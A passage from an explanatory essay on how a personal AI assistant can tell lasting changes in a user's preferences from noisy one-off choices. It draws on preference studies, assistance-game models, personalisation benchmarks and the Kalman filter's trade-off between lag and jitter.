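# When an AI assistant mistakes changed preferences for noise, or noise for changed preferences

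## Drift, noise and the two ways to confuse them

An AI assistant that works for one person over weeks or months builds up an estimate of what that person wants. The estimate may be a written note in the assistant's memory, a profile or a set of probabilities, and the assistant uses it to fill in whatever the person leaves unsaid. Eventually the person asks for something that doesn't fit the estimate. Their preferences may have changed, or this request may be an exception to preferences that are still the same. The assistant should revise its estimate in the first case and keep it in the second, but the two can look identical when the request arrives.

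Suppose a person has had an assistant plan cheap vegetarian dinners for months. It writes the weekly menu and orders the groceries. Then, three evenings in a row, the person tells it to order a steak instead and gives no reason. The next grocery order is due the following morning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. Here the person prefers, or used to prefer, a cheap vegetarian dinner to a steak. The entry also describes a long dispute over whether a preference is anything beyond the choices people make. Behaviourists hold that it only summarises a pattern of choices, while mentalists hold that it exists in the mind and that people choose as they do because of it. Distinguishing drift from noise requires the mentalist view, or something close to it. If the preference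 were only the pattern of orders, the three steaks would be part of that pattern and could not depart from it.

Drift is a lasting change in the preference itself, gradual or sudden. The person has tired of lentils, or has given up vegetarianism. If the preference has drifted, we should expect more steak next week and next month, and complaints if the tofu comes back. The cause may be a new belief rather than a new taste. For example, someone whose blood test shows low iron may switch to red meat without caring more about health than before. For an assistant that plans dinners, this still counts as drift, because the person's ranking of dinners has changed for good. Drift can also be partial. The person used to prefer dinners that were cheap and vegetarian, and steak is neither, but a pay rise would explain only the higher price.

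Noise occurs when a person's words or choices depart from a preference that has not changed, through slips, fatigue, inattention, impulse or poor judgement. For example, someone who usually eats vegetarian food might come home exhausted during a bad week and ask for the first dish on the delivery app, which happens to be steak. If the steak orders are noise, the person should return to the vegetarian menu without prompting. In another bad week, they might just as easily order pizza.

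A context-dependent want, such as a wish for comfort food when ill, varies with circumstances in a stable way, so it is neither drift nor noise. Suppose the person's father is visiting, and they always eat steak together. We would then expect vegetarian dinners from the day he leaves and steak again the next time he comes.

Three steak orders are consistent with all of these explanations. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a paper on memory for personalised assistants, gives a similar example from office work. An assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations, but in week six the user asks for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management (drift), may want brevity in only one kind of meeting (context), or may be making a sarcastic remark after an answer that was too long (noise).

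Collecting more choices does not always show whether a person's preferences have changed or their answers are just noisy. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been mentally tired, which would be a reason to disregard their later answers, or they may have been working out what they really cared about, which would be a reason to trust those answers over the earlier ones. From the choices alone, Keswani and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied to any given participant, and they argue that this is a basic limit of learning preferences from choices.

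### A preference the assistant cannot see

Researchers usually describe the assistant's problem as a partially observable decision process, in which someone has to act repeatedly without seeing the whole situation. Here, the person's preference is hidden. The assistant sees only signals of it, such as orders, remarks and dishes left uneaten, and uses them to form a belief, which is a probability for each preference the person might have. It acts on the belief, sees the next signal and revises the belief.

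People's choices are imperfect signals of their preferences because people don't always choose what they prefer. The common noisy-rational, or Boltzmann, model assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, with one parameter for how reliably they do so. Under this model, a committed vegetarian will occasionally order a steak, so one such order is weak evidence that their preferences have changed.

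Much of the formal work leaves out the possibility that the hidden preference changes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) sets out the standard framework, the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant pursue the same reward but only the human can see the parameters that define it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) defines a version in which those parameters are explicitly static. An assistant built on that assumption can only explain a departure as noise. If someone eats three steaks after months of vegetarian dinners, that explanation is reasonable. But if the steaks went on for a year, the assistant still couldn't represent a change of mind, and would conclude that the person had been half-hearted about vegetables all along. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) objects more generally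 that existing assistance games cannot represent the evolving preferences people bring to a language model.

Other models let preferences change. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) keeps a probability for each goal its human partner might have, treats certain actions as signs of a switch in goal, and adjusts its help to match. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) goes further. In its model, the person's whole cognitive state can change at every step, partly because of the assistant's own actions. That state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. This makes the model general, but it blurs the distinction that matters in the steak example, because a tired mood and a conversion to eating meat both count as changes of state and are separated by how long they last.

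Hossain and colleagues divide the hidden state by duration into stable values that change over months, contextual preferences attached to a domain or project, and transient goals that last for a session. Unless something confirms them, recorded beliefs in these layers fade at base rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day, respectively. Those rates alone would halve confidence in about ten weeks, one week, and a day and a half. By the weekend, the system should have dropped "wants steak tonight" but kept "is a vegetarian."

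That still leaves the question of where to file the three steaks, and the usual clue is repetition. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark that Meta built from anonymised social-media histories, treat isolated contradictions as noise and repeated patterns as a possible shift. They count support in points, one for each explicit action such as a like and half a point for each implicit one such as lingering on a post. A short-term intent needs 3 points. A long-term preference needs 20 if the evidence is explicit. On that scale three steak orders would just about establish that the person wants steak at the moment and would come nowhere near rewriting the profile. (The thresholds suit histories of thousands of events a month, so nobody should carry them over to dinners.)

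Repetition is weaker evidence of a changed preference than it looks. In an invented example, a person with the old preference orders steak one evening in twenty, and a person who now prefers steak orders it four evenings in five. If the chance that the preference has changed is 1% before the first steak, it rises to about 14% after one steak and about 98% after three, counting each order as separate evidence. But if the person with the old preference is so tired one week in twenty that they order whatever is first on the delivery app, and steak is first all week, the same three orders have a single cause. The chance that the preference has changed is then only about 9%. The result depends on whether lapses are assumed to come singly or in runs, and an assistant will rarely have good grounds for either assumption about a particular person.

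### Four outcomes and two errors

If we ignore context, the preference has either drifted or not, and the assistant treats the steaks as either drift or noise.

| | Assistant treats the steaks as drift | Assistant treats the steaks as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in fact | Correct: the menu moves to meat | Under-updating: lentils keep arriving for someone who no longer wants them |
| Noise in fact | Over-updating: steak keeps arriving for someone who still wants lentils | Correct: the old menu resumes |

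An assistant over-updates when it treats noise as drift and changes course even though the person's preferences have not changed. It under-updates when it treats drift as noise and keeps to a preference the person no longer has. Both errors concern how the assistant uses tonight's request for steak when planning later meals. It can deliver the steak without objecting and still leave the standing menu alone.

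Hossain and colleagues measured both errors on synthetic conversations. A memory that favours the most recent information followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but it also updated on 41.2% of the remarks that should have changed nothing, such as sarcasm, typos and weak hints. A memory built on a static summary of the user updated on only 25.4% of those remarks, but followed only 62.8% of the genuine changes. Their own system, which tracks the history of the belief and can ask the user when in doubt, followed 83.5% of genuine changes and updated on 8.9% of the other remarks. They generated the benchmark's episodes themselves, so the absolute figures mean little outside it. The comparison suggests that some of the conflict between the two errors comes from crude methods, and that better evidence about the person reduces both.

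An unsure assistant that does nothing still has a place in the table. The grocery order is due on the fourth morning, and if the assistant leaves the menu as it stands, a week of lentils arrives. That outcome belongs in the right-hand column, whatever the assistant's reasons were. Hossain and colleagues accordingly list "retain the existing belief" among the six actions open to their system, alongside revising it and asking the user. As a limiting case, they also tested a model with no memory of the user, which took in no false updates and followed no genuine ones. Keeping the old plan is not neutral for a person whose preferences have drifted. It feels neutral mainly because it takes no effort and leaves no trace.

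### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

The table combines errors in what the assistant believes about the person with errors in what it does, though either can occur without the other. An assistant might be nearly certain that the person now eats meat and still send the vegetarian order, because the weekly order repeats by default. Another might wrongly believe that the person has started eating meat, but do no harm because it checks before changing the menu. How sure an assistant should be before it acts depends on how bad each mistake would be, so two assistants with the same belief can reasonably act differently.

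Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that current language models went wrong mostly at the second step. In their running example, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, later talks about trying bakeries in her area, and eventually mentions in passing that she has come to like sweet things. They gave eight models conversations like this one. When the models had to choose from four replies, two of them suitable, they chose a suitable one 83.5% of the time in cases where newer evidence had overturned the old preference (guessing would score 50%). When they had to write their own replies, 47.9% were suitable, and the most common fault was continuing to act on the old preference. When told which approach was right, the models carried it out on 95% of turns. Dey and colleagues also report that the models' internal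 activations carried information about whether the preference still held, but that this information did not determine the replies.

Picking a good reply from a list is easier than noticing unprompted that something has changed, so the gap between the two scores probably overstates how well the models had understood the user. Still, the result matters for diagnosis, because an assistant that keeps recommending savoury snacks can look as if it missed the change when it had in fact registered it. In that case, giving it a better memory will not help much.

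An assistant that correctly recognizes a changed preference may still not know what to do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could be certain that her preference had changed and still be unsure whether the new preference has authority over the old one, which, unlike the change itself, is not a question of fact.

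### Wants that come and go with circumstances

The father's visit doesn't fit in the table because it is neither drift nor noise. Suppose the assistant has to choose one of them. If it chooses drift, it rewrites the standing preference and keeps putting steak on the menu after he has gone home. If it chooses noise, it gets this week's menu wrong, learns nothing, and makes the same mistake on his next visit. The person wanted steak on those evenings, even on reflection, and will want it again in the same circumstances. Their full preference, vegetarian dinners except when the father is visiting, never changed.

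The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Erna, a dinner guest, declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Someone who recorded only whether she took the apple in each case would see a reversal and might attribute it to fickleness or a new liking for fruit, even though neither her manners nor her taste for apples had changed.

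The assistant should attach a condition to the new preference and keep the old one. Hossain and colleagues call this scoping, and their example is a user who asks for brevity in a daily stand-up meeting but still wants depth in design reviews. When a conversation switched context in this way, their system scoped the preference in 71% of cases. A comparison system, which replaces a stored claim whenever a new one contradicts it, did so in 4%. A memory that replaces claims this way over-updates twice per visit, once when the father arrives and once when he leaves.

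Scoping works only if the assistant can detect the circumstance. Jiang and colleagues separate lasting preferences from short-term intents, which are tied to an occasion such as a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation and lapse when it is over. A calendar entry may reveal such an occasion, but people don't record every visit. An assistant that doesn't know about the father's visits sees steak appear for three evenings, vanish for two months and appear again. It may need a third visit, or the answer to one question, before it has reason to look for a condition.

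## How often people's answers vary and how often their preferences change

How an assistant should interpret three steak orders depends on how often people depart from a preference they still hold and how often the preference itself changes. In the earlier example, the person departed from the old preference one evening in twenty, and the chance that the preference had changed was 1%, so three separate orders made a change about 98% likely. If the person departs from the old preference one evening in five instead, a change is about 39% likely. If that same person has also just been through something that changes people's preferences about one time in six, the likelihood rises above 90%. Researchers have measured rates like these in a few settings, but not for dinner orders.

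### Asking the same question again

For the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people online and invited them to five sessions. They analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions; 132 of these completed all five. Sessions took about 22 minutes each and were about two days apart, so all five took a little over eight days on average.

In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical patients described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants, life-years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants would not recognise them. In the easiest of these six, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four facts favoured each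 patient.

Response stability is the share of times a participant gave their more common answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly. Picking the same patient all ten times scores 1, while tossing a coin each time would score about 0.62 on average, because one answer usually gets ahead by chance. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The rate for coin-tossing would be 38%, so even on the least stable comparisons, participants did this only about half as often as if they had been guessing.

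Only some of these departures are noise, and the stability score can't show how many because it pools inconsistency within a session with inconsistency between sessions. Each comparison appeared twice in the same session, and few people change their minds within 22 minutes about who deserves a kidney, so inconsistency within a session is mostly noise. Any extra inconsistency between sessions could be drift in people's preferences.

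Participants were less consistent on comparisons they found close, when they weighed more facts, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the variation is not just random noise. But the noisy-rational model predicts less consistency on close comparisons, so that result doesn't support their conclusion. A small lapse is enough to reverse the answer when two patients seem about equally deserving, but not when one is well ahead. For an assistant, this makes a departure on a close call weak evidence of drift, much weaker than a departure on something the person used to find easy.

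Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a logistic model to each participant's 60 answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means the two models always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so the two models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. But this error shouldn't grow with the gap between sessions, so the weak trend is some evidence that people's way of choosing shifted within days.

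The researchers then split the participants at the median on each measure and described how each of the four groups changed.

| | Models stable across sessions | Models unstable across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stable | 147 people, who relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them | 49 people, who did the same but began by weighing more facts |
| Answers unstable | 55 people, who weighed many facts throughout and changed little | 153 people, who weighed many facts and gave them different weights from session to session |

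A median split labels about half the participants "unstable" however they answer, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. They do show that the two kinds of instability tend to occur together (the correlation between the measures was 0.65). Some of that overlap is automatic, since anyone who answers at random will also produce models that keep changing. This may explain the 153 people with shifting weights. They answered faster than the 55 whose models stayed stable, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have considered each comparison separately or answered more randomly.

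The answers of these 153 participants were hard to predict. A neural network trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than in the group that was stable on both measures. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, though that model did worse on every group. The researchers also trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four tests, its error rate for the 153 rose as the training answers got older. Pure noise would produce a high but flat error rate, so the rise suggests that at least some of these people's preferences were drifting, in addition to any noise.

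The people with stable answers may have been either tired or simplifying on purpose. A tired person who skips the line about a patient's drinking and a person who has decided that drinking shouldn't count will choose the same patients, so the fitted weights can't be used to tell them apart. The gap of about two days between sessions helps a little, because tiredness from one sitting should have worn off by the next, though growing boredom with the whole study would not have.

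Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. These scores differed most from what participants' choices implied in the two groups with stable answers, probably because these people still listed facts that they barely used. This is slight evidence that they hadn't deliberately decided to drop those facts, since they would presumably have reported doing so. But the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and there was no clear difference when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

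### Rating preferences before and after an event

The kidney study covered only eight days of hypothetical decisions, so it can't show how often everyday preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a 13-week study that followed 160 people through seven surveys about two weeks apart. The study's purpose was to find a realistic rate of change for the simulated users in the paper's benchmark, which tests whether language models keep up with changed preferences.

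In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk-taking, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. The released data contain 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues had complete before-and-after ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that criterion, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The rate depends heavily on the cut-off, and is 69.6% with a cut-off of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four.

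Three points is half the scale, enough to take someone from liking a thing to mildly disliking it. A person who gives a 5 one fortnight and a 6 the next therefore doesn't count as having changed. Requiring two ratings to move also guards against a single misclick. The upper limit of five matches how the benchmark changes its simulated users, and it excludes anyone whose six ratings all jumped at once. Some of those people were probably answering carelessly, but others may have changed the most thoroughly.

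Larger noise can still be mistaken for change. Suppose that no preferences changed, and that each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points or more. Two to five of the six ratings would then move after about 17.5% of events, which would account for the entire effect. If the chance were 5%, noise would produce only about 3%. The interpretation therefore depends on how often people's ratings jump by three points when nothing has happened to them. The delayed and cancelled events could have helped show this, because if ratings jump as often when a trip falls through, the trip is not what changed them. Li and colleagues excluded those events from the estimate, but they released the data, so someone else can check. Noise is also not always independent. Just as one tiring week can produce three steaks, a bad mood on the day of the survey may lead someone to mark down several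 things at once.

The criterion also doesn't separate lasting changes from temporary ones, since it compares only two ratings made two weeks apart. Someone who has just been to a crowded festival might raise their rating of quiet evenings from 4 to 7, then return to 4 a month later. The later surveys asked about the same preferences, so the data could show which changes lasted, but the 17.5% figure includes both kinds.

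Finally, participants had chosen the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so 17.5% is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how often a planned event brings a large and lasting change in several preferences. It also leaves out smaller changes and changes in a single preference, which an assistant would still need to notice. The events were new experiences that people had planned, and an unplanned illness or redundancy might well have a larger effect. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

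### Answers with no preference behind them

Both studies assume that people had preferences behind their answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a language model's replies and developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred. The worry goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random.

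Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they haven't fully settled.

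Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could be read as either balanced or evasive.

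The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 inconsistent cases, not among all ratings. The classification also relied heavily on the content being rated. Inconsistent ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. That is reasonable, but it means the counts partly reflect what people happened to be rating.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common such variation is. It includes three pairs of prompts that have the same meaning in different words, and 100 people scored how harmful they were. In 71% of cases a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. One person scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. (Ghafouri and colleagues also give an inconsistency rate of 36% for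 this dataset, but that includes pairs with different meanings, for which different scores may be correct.)

The inconsistency also seemed to be biased in one direction. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this could be an effect of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if lapses are biased in one direction, an assistant can't recover someone's preference just by averaging many of their choices. This seems quite likely with dinners, because tired people order what is quick and filling, and their average order then overstates how much they want that kind of food.

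An assistant also could not easily guess how noisy a particular person's answers are, because demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between annotators. It would have to estimate each person's inconsistency from their own repeated choices.

### Whether there is anything to get wrong

The view that people construct preferences when asked for them is much older than RLHF. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the experiments behind it in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one of them, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which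 they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first put a higher price on the second.

The bets were the same whether people were choosing between them or pricing them. Slovic's explanation for the reversals is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Sceptical economists repeated the experiments with larger stakes and stricter controls, and the reversals mostly persisted. This is a practical problem for an assistant that learns from several kinds of signal. Someone who orders lentils but gives steak the higher star rating may have changed their mind, or may only have answered two different questions.

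It also raises an objection to the distinction between drift and noise. If the person's wish for steak formed only when they opened the delivery app, they had no standing preference for it to depart from. The assistant could not then be wrong about whether the steak was a lapse or next week's lentils were a return to what the person really wants, because there would be no fact about either.

The evidence that people construct preferences when asked comes mostly from choices they had little practice in making, such as odd gambles, kidney allocation and ratings of chatbot replies. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a domain is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. They tested this with annoying noises, which hardly anyone has practice in choosing between. Their 84 student participants developed stable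 preferences fastest if they had first faced real trade-offs between loudness, duration and payment, and in further experiments repeated choosing also made preferences steadier. Slovic reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has eaten vegetarian dinners for months has had plenty of practice, so the objection that preferences are constructed is much stronger for someone in the first week of a new diet. It is also much stronger for the kidney study's participants, whose narrowing attention to a few facts may have been this kind of learning.

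An assistant can be wrong about a person's preference even if the person constructed it on the spot. If it changes the menu because someone ordered steak, it is predicting that they will still be ordering steak next month and that, once rested and looking back, they will be glad they did. Either prediction can turn out to be false. Ghafouri and colleagues use similar criteria to identify genuine preferences, which they expect to last, survive rewording, predict what people do and fit with the person's related attitudes. A choice made on the spot can later meet all of these criteria.

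Later endorsement is a weaker test than it seems, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and then justify the choice. On four trials each, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some wrote confident defences of the reply they had rejected. The texts were unfamiliar and mattered little to them. In an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps. So a person's later endorsement of a choice is probably better evidence when the choice is vegetarianism than when it is the tone of an email. Even with vegetarianism, an assistant learns little by telling someone they now prefer steak and getting their agreement.

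Persistence can mislead too, because people often stick with defaults. If someone eats steak for a month, that is good evidence of a changed preference only if they could easily have gone back to lentils. The tests of persistence and endorsement can also disagree. A smoker may keep smoking for years without endorsing the habit, and a new dieter may fully endorse a diet but abandon it within days. Even if the assistant could predict both people perfectly, it would still have to make a value judgment about which test should count.

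Sometimes a person has no preference between two options for the assistant to find. For example, they order steak one week and lentils the next, are equally content with both, and give a different answer each time someone asks which they prefer. The assistant can still make a mistake by recording a preference anyway and then treating the next order as a departure from it.

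## How the learning rate produces both errors

Each time a person orders dinner, their assistant updates its estimate of what they want. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap between the expected order and the actual one that the update closes. At 0 the assistant ignores the order, and at 1 it discards its earlier estimate and relies on the latest order alone. A high rate makes the assistant over-update, because every lapse shifts the estimate too far, while a low rate makes it under-update, because the estimate is slow to reflect a real change. If the assistant can adjust only this rate, it can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

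To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant tracks a single number, the grams of protein the person wants at dinner. A lentil dinner has about 30 grams and a steak dinner about 50. The amount the person wants shifts slightly from one dinner to the next (drift), and each order differs from that amount at random (noise).

### The Kalman filter

If the drift and the noise both follow normal distributions of known size, the best way to track the preference is the Kalman filter, an engineering method from 1960. Neuroscientists also use it to model how people and animals learn, and the version here comes from Piray and Daw's *A model for learning based on the joint estimation* (2021). At each dinner t, the true preference equals the previous one plus a random step with variance v, and the order equals the true preference plus a random error with variance s. Piray and Daw call v "volatility"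 and s "stochasticity". Variance is the average squared size of these steps or errors, so a noise variance of 100 means that orders typically miss the true preference by about 10 grams.

The filter keeps an estimate m of the preference and a variance w, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. When an order o arrives, it makes four calculations:

- Prediction error: δₜ = oₜ − mₜ
- Learning rate: αₜ = (wₜ + v) / (wₜ + v + s)
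- New estimate: mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + αₜδₜ
- New uncertainty: wₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)(wₜ + v)

Before the assistant sees tonight's order, its uncertainty about the person's preference is w + v, which is the uncertainty left after the last dinner plus one more step of drift. The learning rate is that uncertainty divided by the total uncertainty about the order, which also includes noise. The rate should be higher when preferences drift more, because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date, and lower when orders are noisier, because each order reveals less about what the person wants.

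If v = 1 and s = 100, the preference moves by about 1 gram per dinner and orders differ from it by about 10 grams. For an assistant that starts out very unsure about a new user (w = 100), the learning rate is 0.50 for the first order, 0.12 for the tenth, and eventually about 0.095. If the estimate has settled at 30 grams and the person then orders a steak, the prediction error is 20, so the estimate rises to just under 32. After three steaks in a row, it is about 35. A fixed rate of 0.9 would have raised it to 50, and a fixed rate of 0.01 would have left it below 31.

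The learning rate depends on v, s and the number of orders so far, but not on what the person ordered. Three surprising steak orders change the estimate but don't raise the rate. If v is 0, the rate falls to roughly 1/n at the nth order, and the estimate becomes a plain average of everything the person has ordered. An assistance game with a fixed human preference also assumes that v is 0, so the more orders an assistant designed that way has seen, the less a surprising new one changes its estimate.

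### Lag and jitter

Once the rate has settled it is a constant, K, and many simpler systems use a constant from the start. The long-run cost of any K follows from one line of algebra. Let E be the average squared error just after an update. Before the next order the preference takes another step, which raises the squared error to E + v. The update then keeps a share (1 − K) of the old error and adds a share K of the new order's noise. The two are independent, so their squares add:

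E = (1 − K)²(E + v) + K²s

Solving for E gives

E = [(1 − K)²v + K²s] / [K(2 − K)]

The part with v is lag, the error from trailing behind a preference that has changed, and the part with s is jitter, the error from responding to noise. Raising K always reduces lag and increases jitter. The results for v = 1 and s = 100 are as follows.

| Learning rate K | Lag | Jitter | Total squared error | Typical miss, in grams |
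|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.3 | 0.5 | about 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.095 | 4.5 | 5.0 | about 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 81.8 | about 82 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

At 0.9 the assistant more or less copies the last order, so its menu is about as erratic as the person's worst evenings. At 0.01 the menu is very steady, but after a sudden lasting change the assistant needs 69 dinners to close half the gap, compared with seven at the best rate. (The same arithmetic decides how many signals it takes to steer an assistant on purpose.)

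The best rate depends only on the ratio of v to s, so no single rate suits every ratio. Suppose a developer sets K to 0.5 for everyone. For the person above, the squared error is about 34, nearly all of it jitter, because the assistant over-updates. The best rate would give 9.5. For someone with the opposite profile, v = 100 and s = 1, the error is also about 34, but nearly all of it is lag, because the assistant under-updates. The best rate would give about 1.

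When K is 1, the error equals s and can't get any worse, because the assistant always has the latest order to go on, but as K approaches 0, the error grows without limit. In the example, a rate of 0.005 is about as bad as a rate of 1. If an assistant starts with a perfect estimate and never updates it, its expected squared error grows by 1 at each dinner. After 100 dinners, it does as badly as an assistant that always sets its estimate to the latest order.

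Plain averaging fails the same way, but more slowly. *LATTE* (2026), which forecasts how a user's tastes will develop so that a language model can write for them, proves that a static average of someone's history can have a lower squared error than their latest state when drift is small relative to noise. With more drift, the average becomes outdated. In the protein example, the average of all past orders is more accurate than the latest order for about the first 300 dinners and less accurate after that. *LATTE* also covers a case that the Kalman filter above leaves out, in which the preference moves steadily in one direction. A forecast that extends the trend can then remove the lag from averaging.

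A low learning rate can be safer than a high one. The formula's unlimited error depends on a preference that can drift any distance, but the amount of protein someone wants at dinner has limits. Many preferences probably move around a usual level. If an assistant stays at that level and never updates, its squared error is the variance of the preference around it. Where that variance is smaller than s, never updating produces a smaller error than treating every order as the true preference.

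The result also depends on squaring the error, which makes a miss of 40 grams four times as bad as a miss of 20. If the person instead throws away any dinner that is more than 15 grams off, each miss wastes one dinner, and the loss from a frozen estimate has an upper limit too.

### Working out which source is which

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows v and s. In practice it has to estimate both from the same orders. Larger values of either make the orders more scattered, but drift raises the correlation between successive orders, while noise lowers it. If the person has come to want 45 grams, tomorrow's order will probably be near 45 as well, whereas a lapse tonight doesn't help predict tomorrow's order.

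This clue can be very hard to detect. The expected squared difference between two orders placed n dinners apart is nv + 2s. In the example, that is 201 for consecutive dinners, of which drift contributes 1, and 400 for dinners 200 apart, of which drift contributes half. So the assistant would need more than six months of dinners before drift contributed as much as noise to the difference between any two orders. The kidney study's comparison of sessions further apart relied on the same principle.

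Piray and Daw built a learner that estimates both sources of scatter at once. It holds 100 guesses about the current values of v and s, and runs a separate Kalman filter for each. After every observation, the guesses whose filters predicted it well gain weight, and the learner's learning rate is the weighted average of the filters' rates. Scatter that the learner attributes to drift no longer counts as evidence of noise, so raising one estimate tends to lower the other.

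They tested this learner in a two-by-two simulation with a drift variance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 or 3, none of which it knew in advance. If it had known the values, the formula above gives these best rates:

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Drift variance 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the learner estimated both variances well enough to raise its learning rate when drift increased and lower it when noise increased.

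Piray and Daw then fixed the learner's estimates of noise and drift, one at a time. With the noise estimate fixed, the learner could attribute extra scatter only to drift, so when the true noise rose, it raised its learning rate when it should have lowered it. With the drift estimate fixed, it made the opposite mistake: when the preference started changing faster, it attributed the surprises to noise and lowered its learning rate.

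A learner that can't represent noise over-updates most when the person's choices are least reliable, and one that can't represent drift under-updates most when the person's preferences are changing fastest. Both are worse than a badly chosen constant learning rate, which at least doesn't rise in response to noise or fall in response to drift.

Animal experiments offer some support for the idea that learners respond to the pattern of surprises as well as their number. If food has always followed a signal, animals quickly stop responding to the signal once the food stops. If food followed it only half the time, they keep responding for longer, even though they received fewer rewards. Piray and Daw argue that the patchy rewards taught the animals to expect noise.

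A study of rats also provides evidence for the reversal. A sudden change in what a signal predicted made healthy rats learn faster afterwards, but made rats with damage to part of the amygdala learn more slowly. The model predicts this if the damage impairs the ability to detect change. However, Piray and Daw chose these experiments to illustrate the model, and they acknowledge that many of the individual results may have other explanations.

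Some personalisation software could make the same kind of mistake. *PEARL* (2026) describes a small model that learns a user's preferences and becomes less certain of them wherever its prediction errors are surprisingly high, so it can relearn quickly after a change. The paper reports that this does little harm when preferences stay the same. A harder case is a user whose preferences stay the same but whose choices become more erratic, perhaps during an exhausting month. The model's prediction errors rise then too, and a rule that responds only to the size of the errors will mistake the erratic choices for a change in preferences.

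### People in the assistant's position

In several recent experiments, people face the same problem as the assistant. They see noisy signals of a hidden value that sometimes changes, and researchers measure how much each signal changes their estimate of that value.

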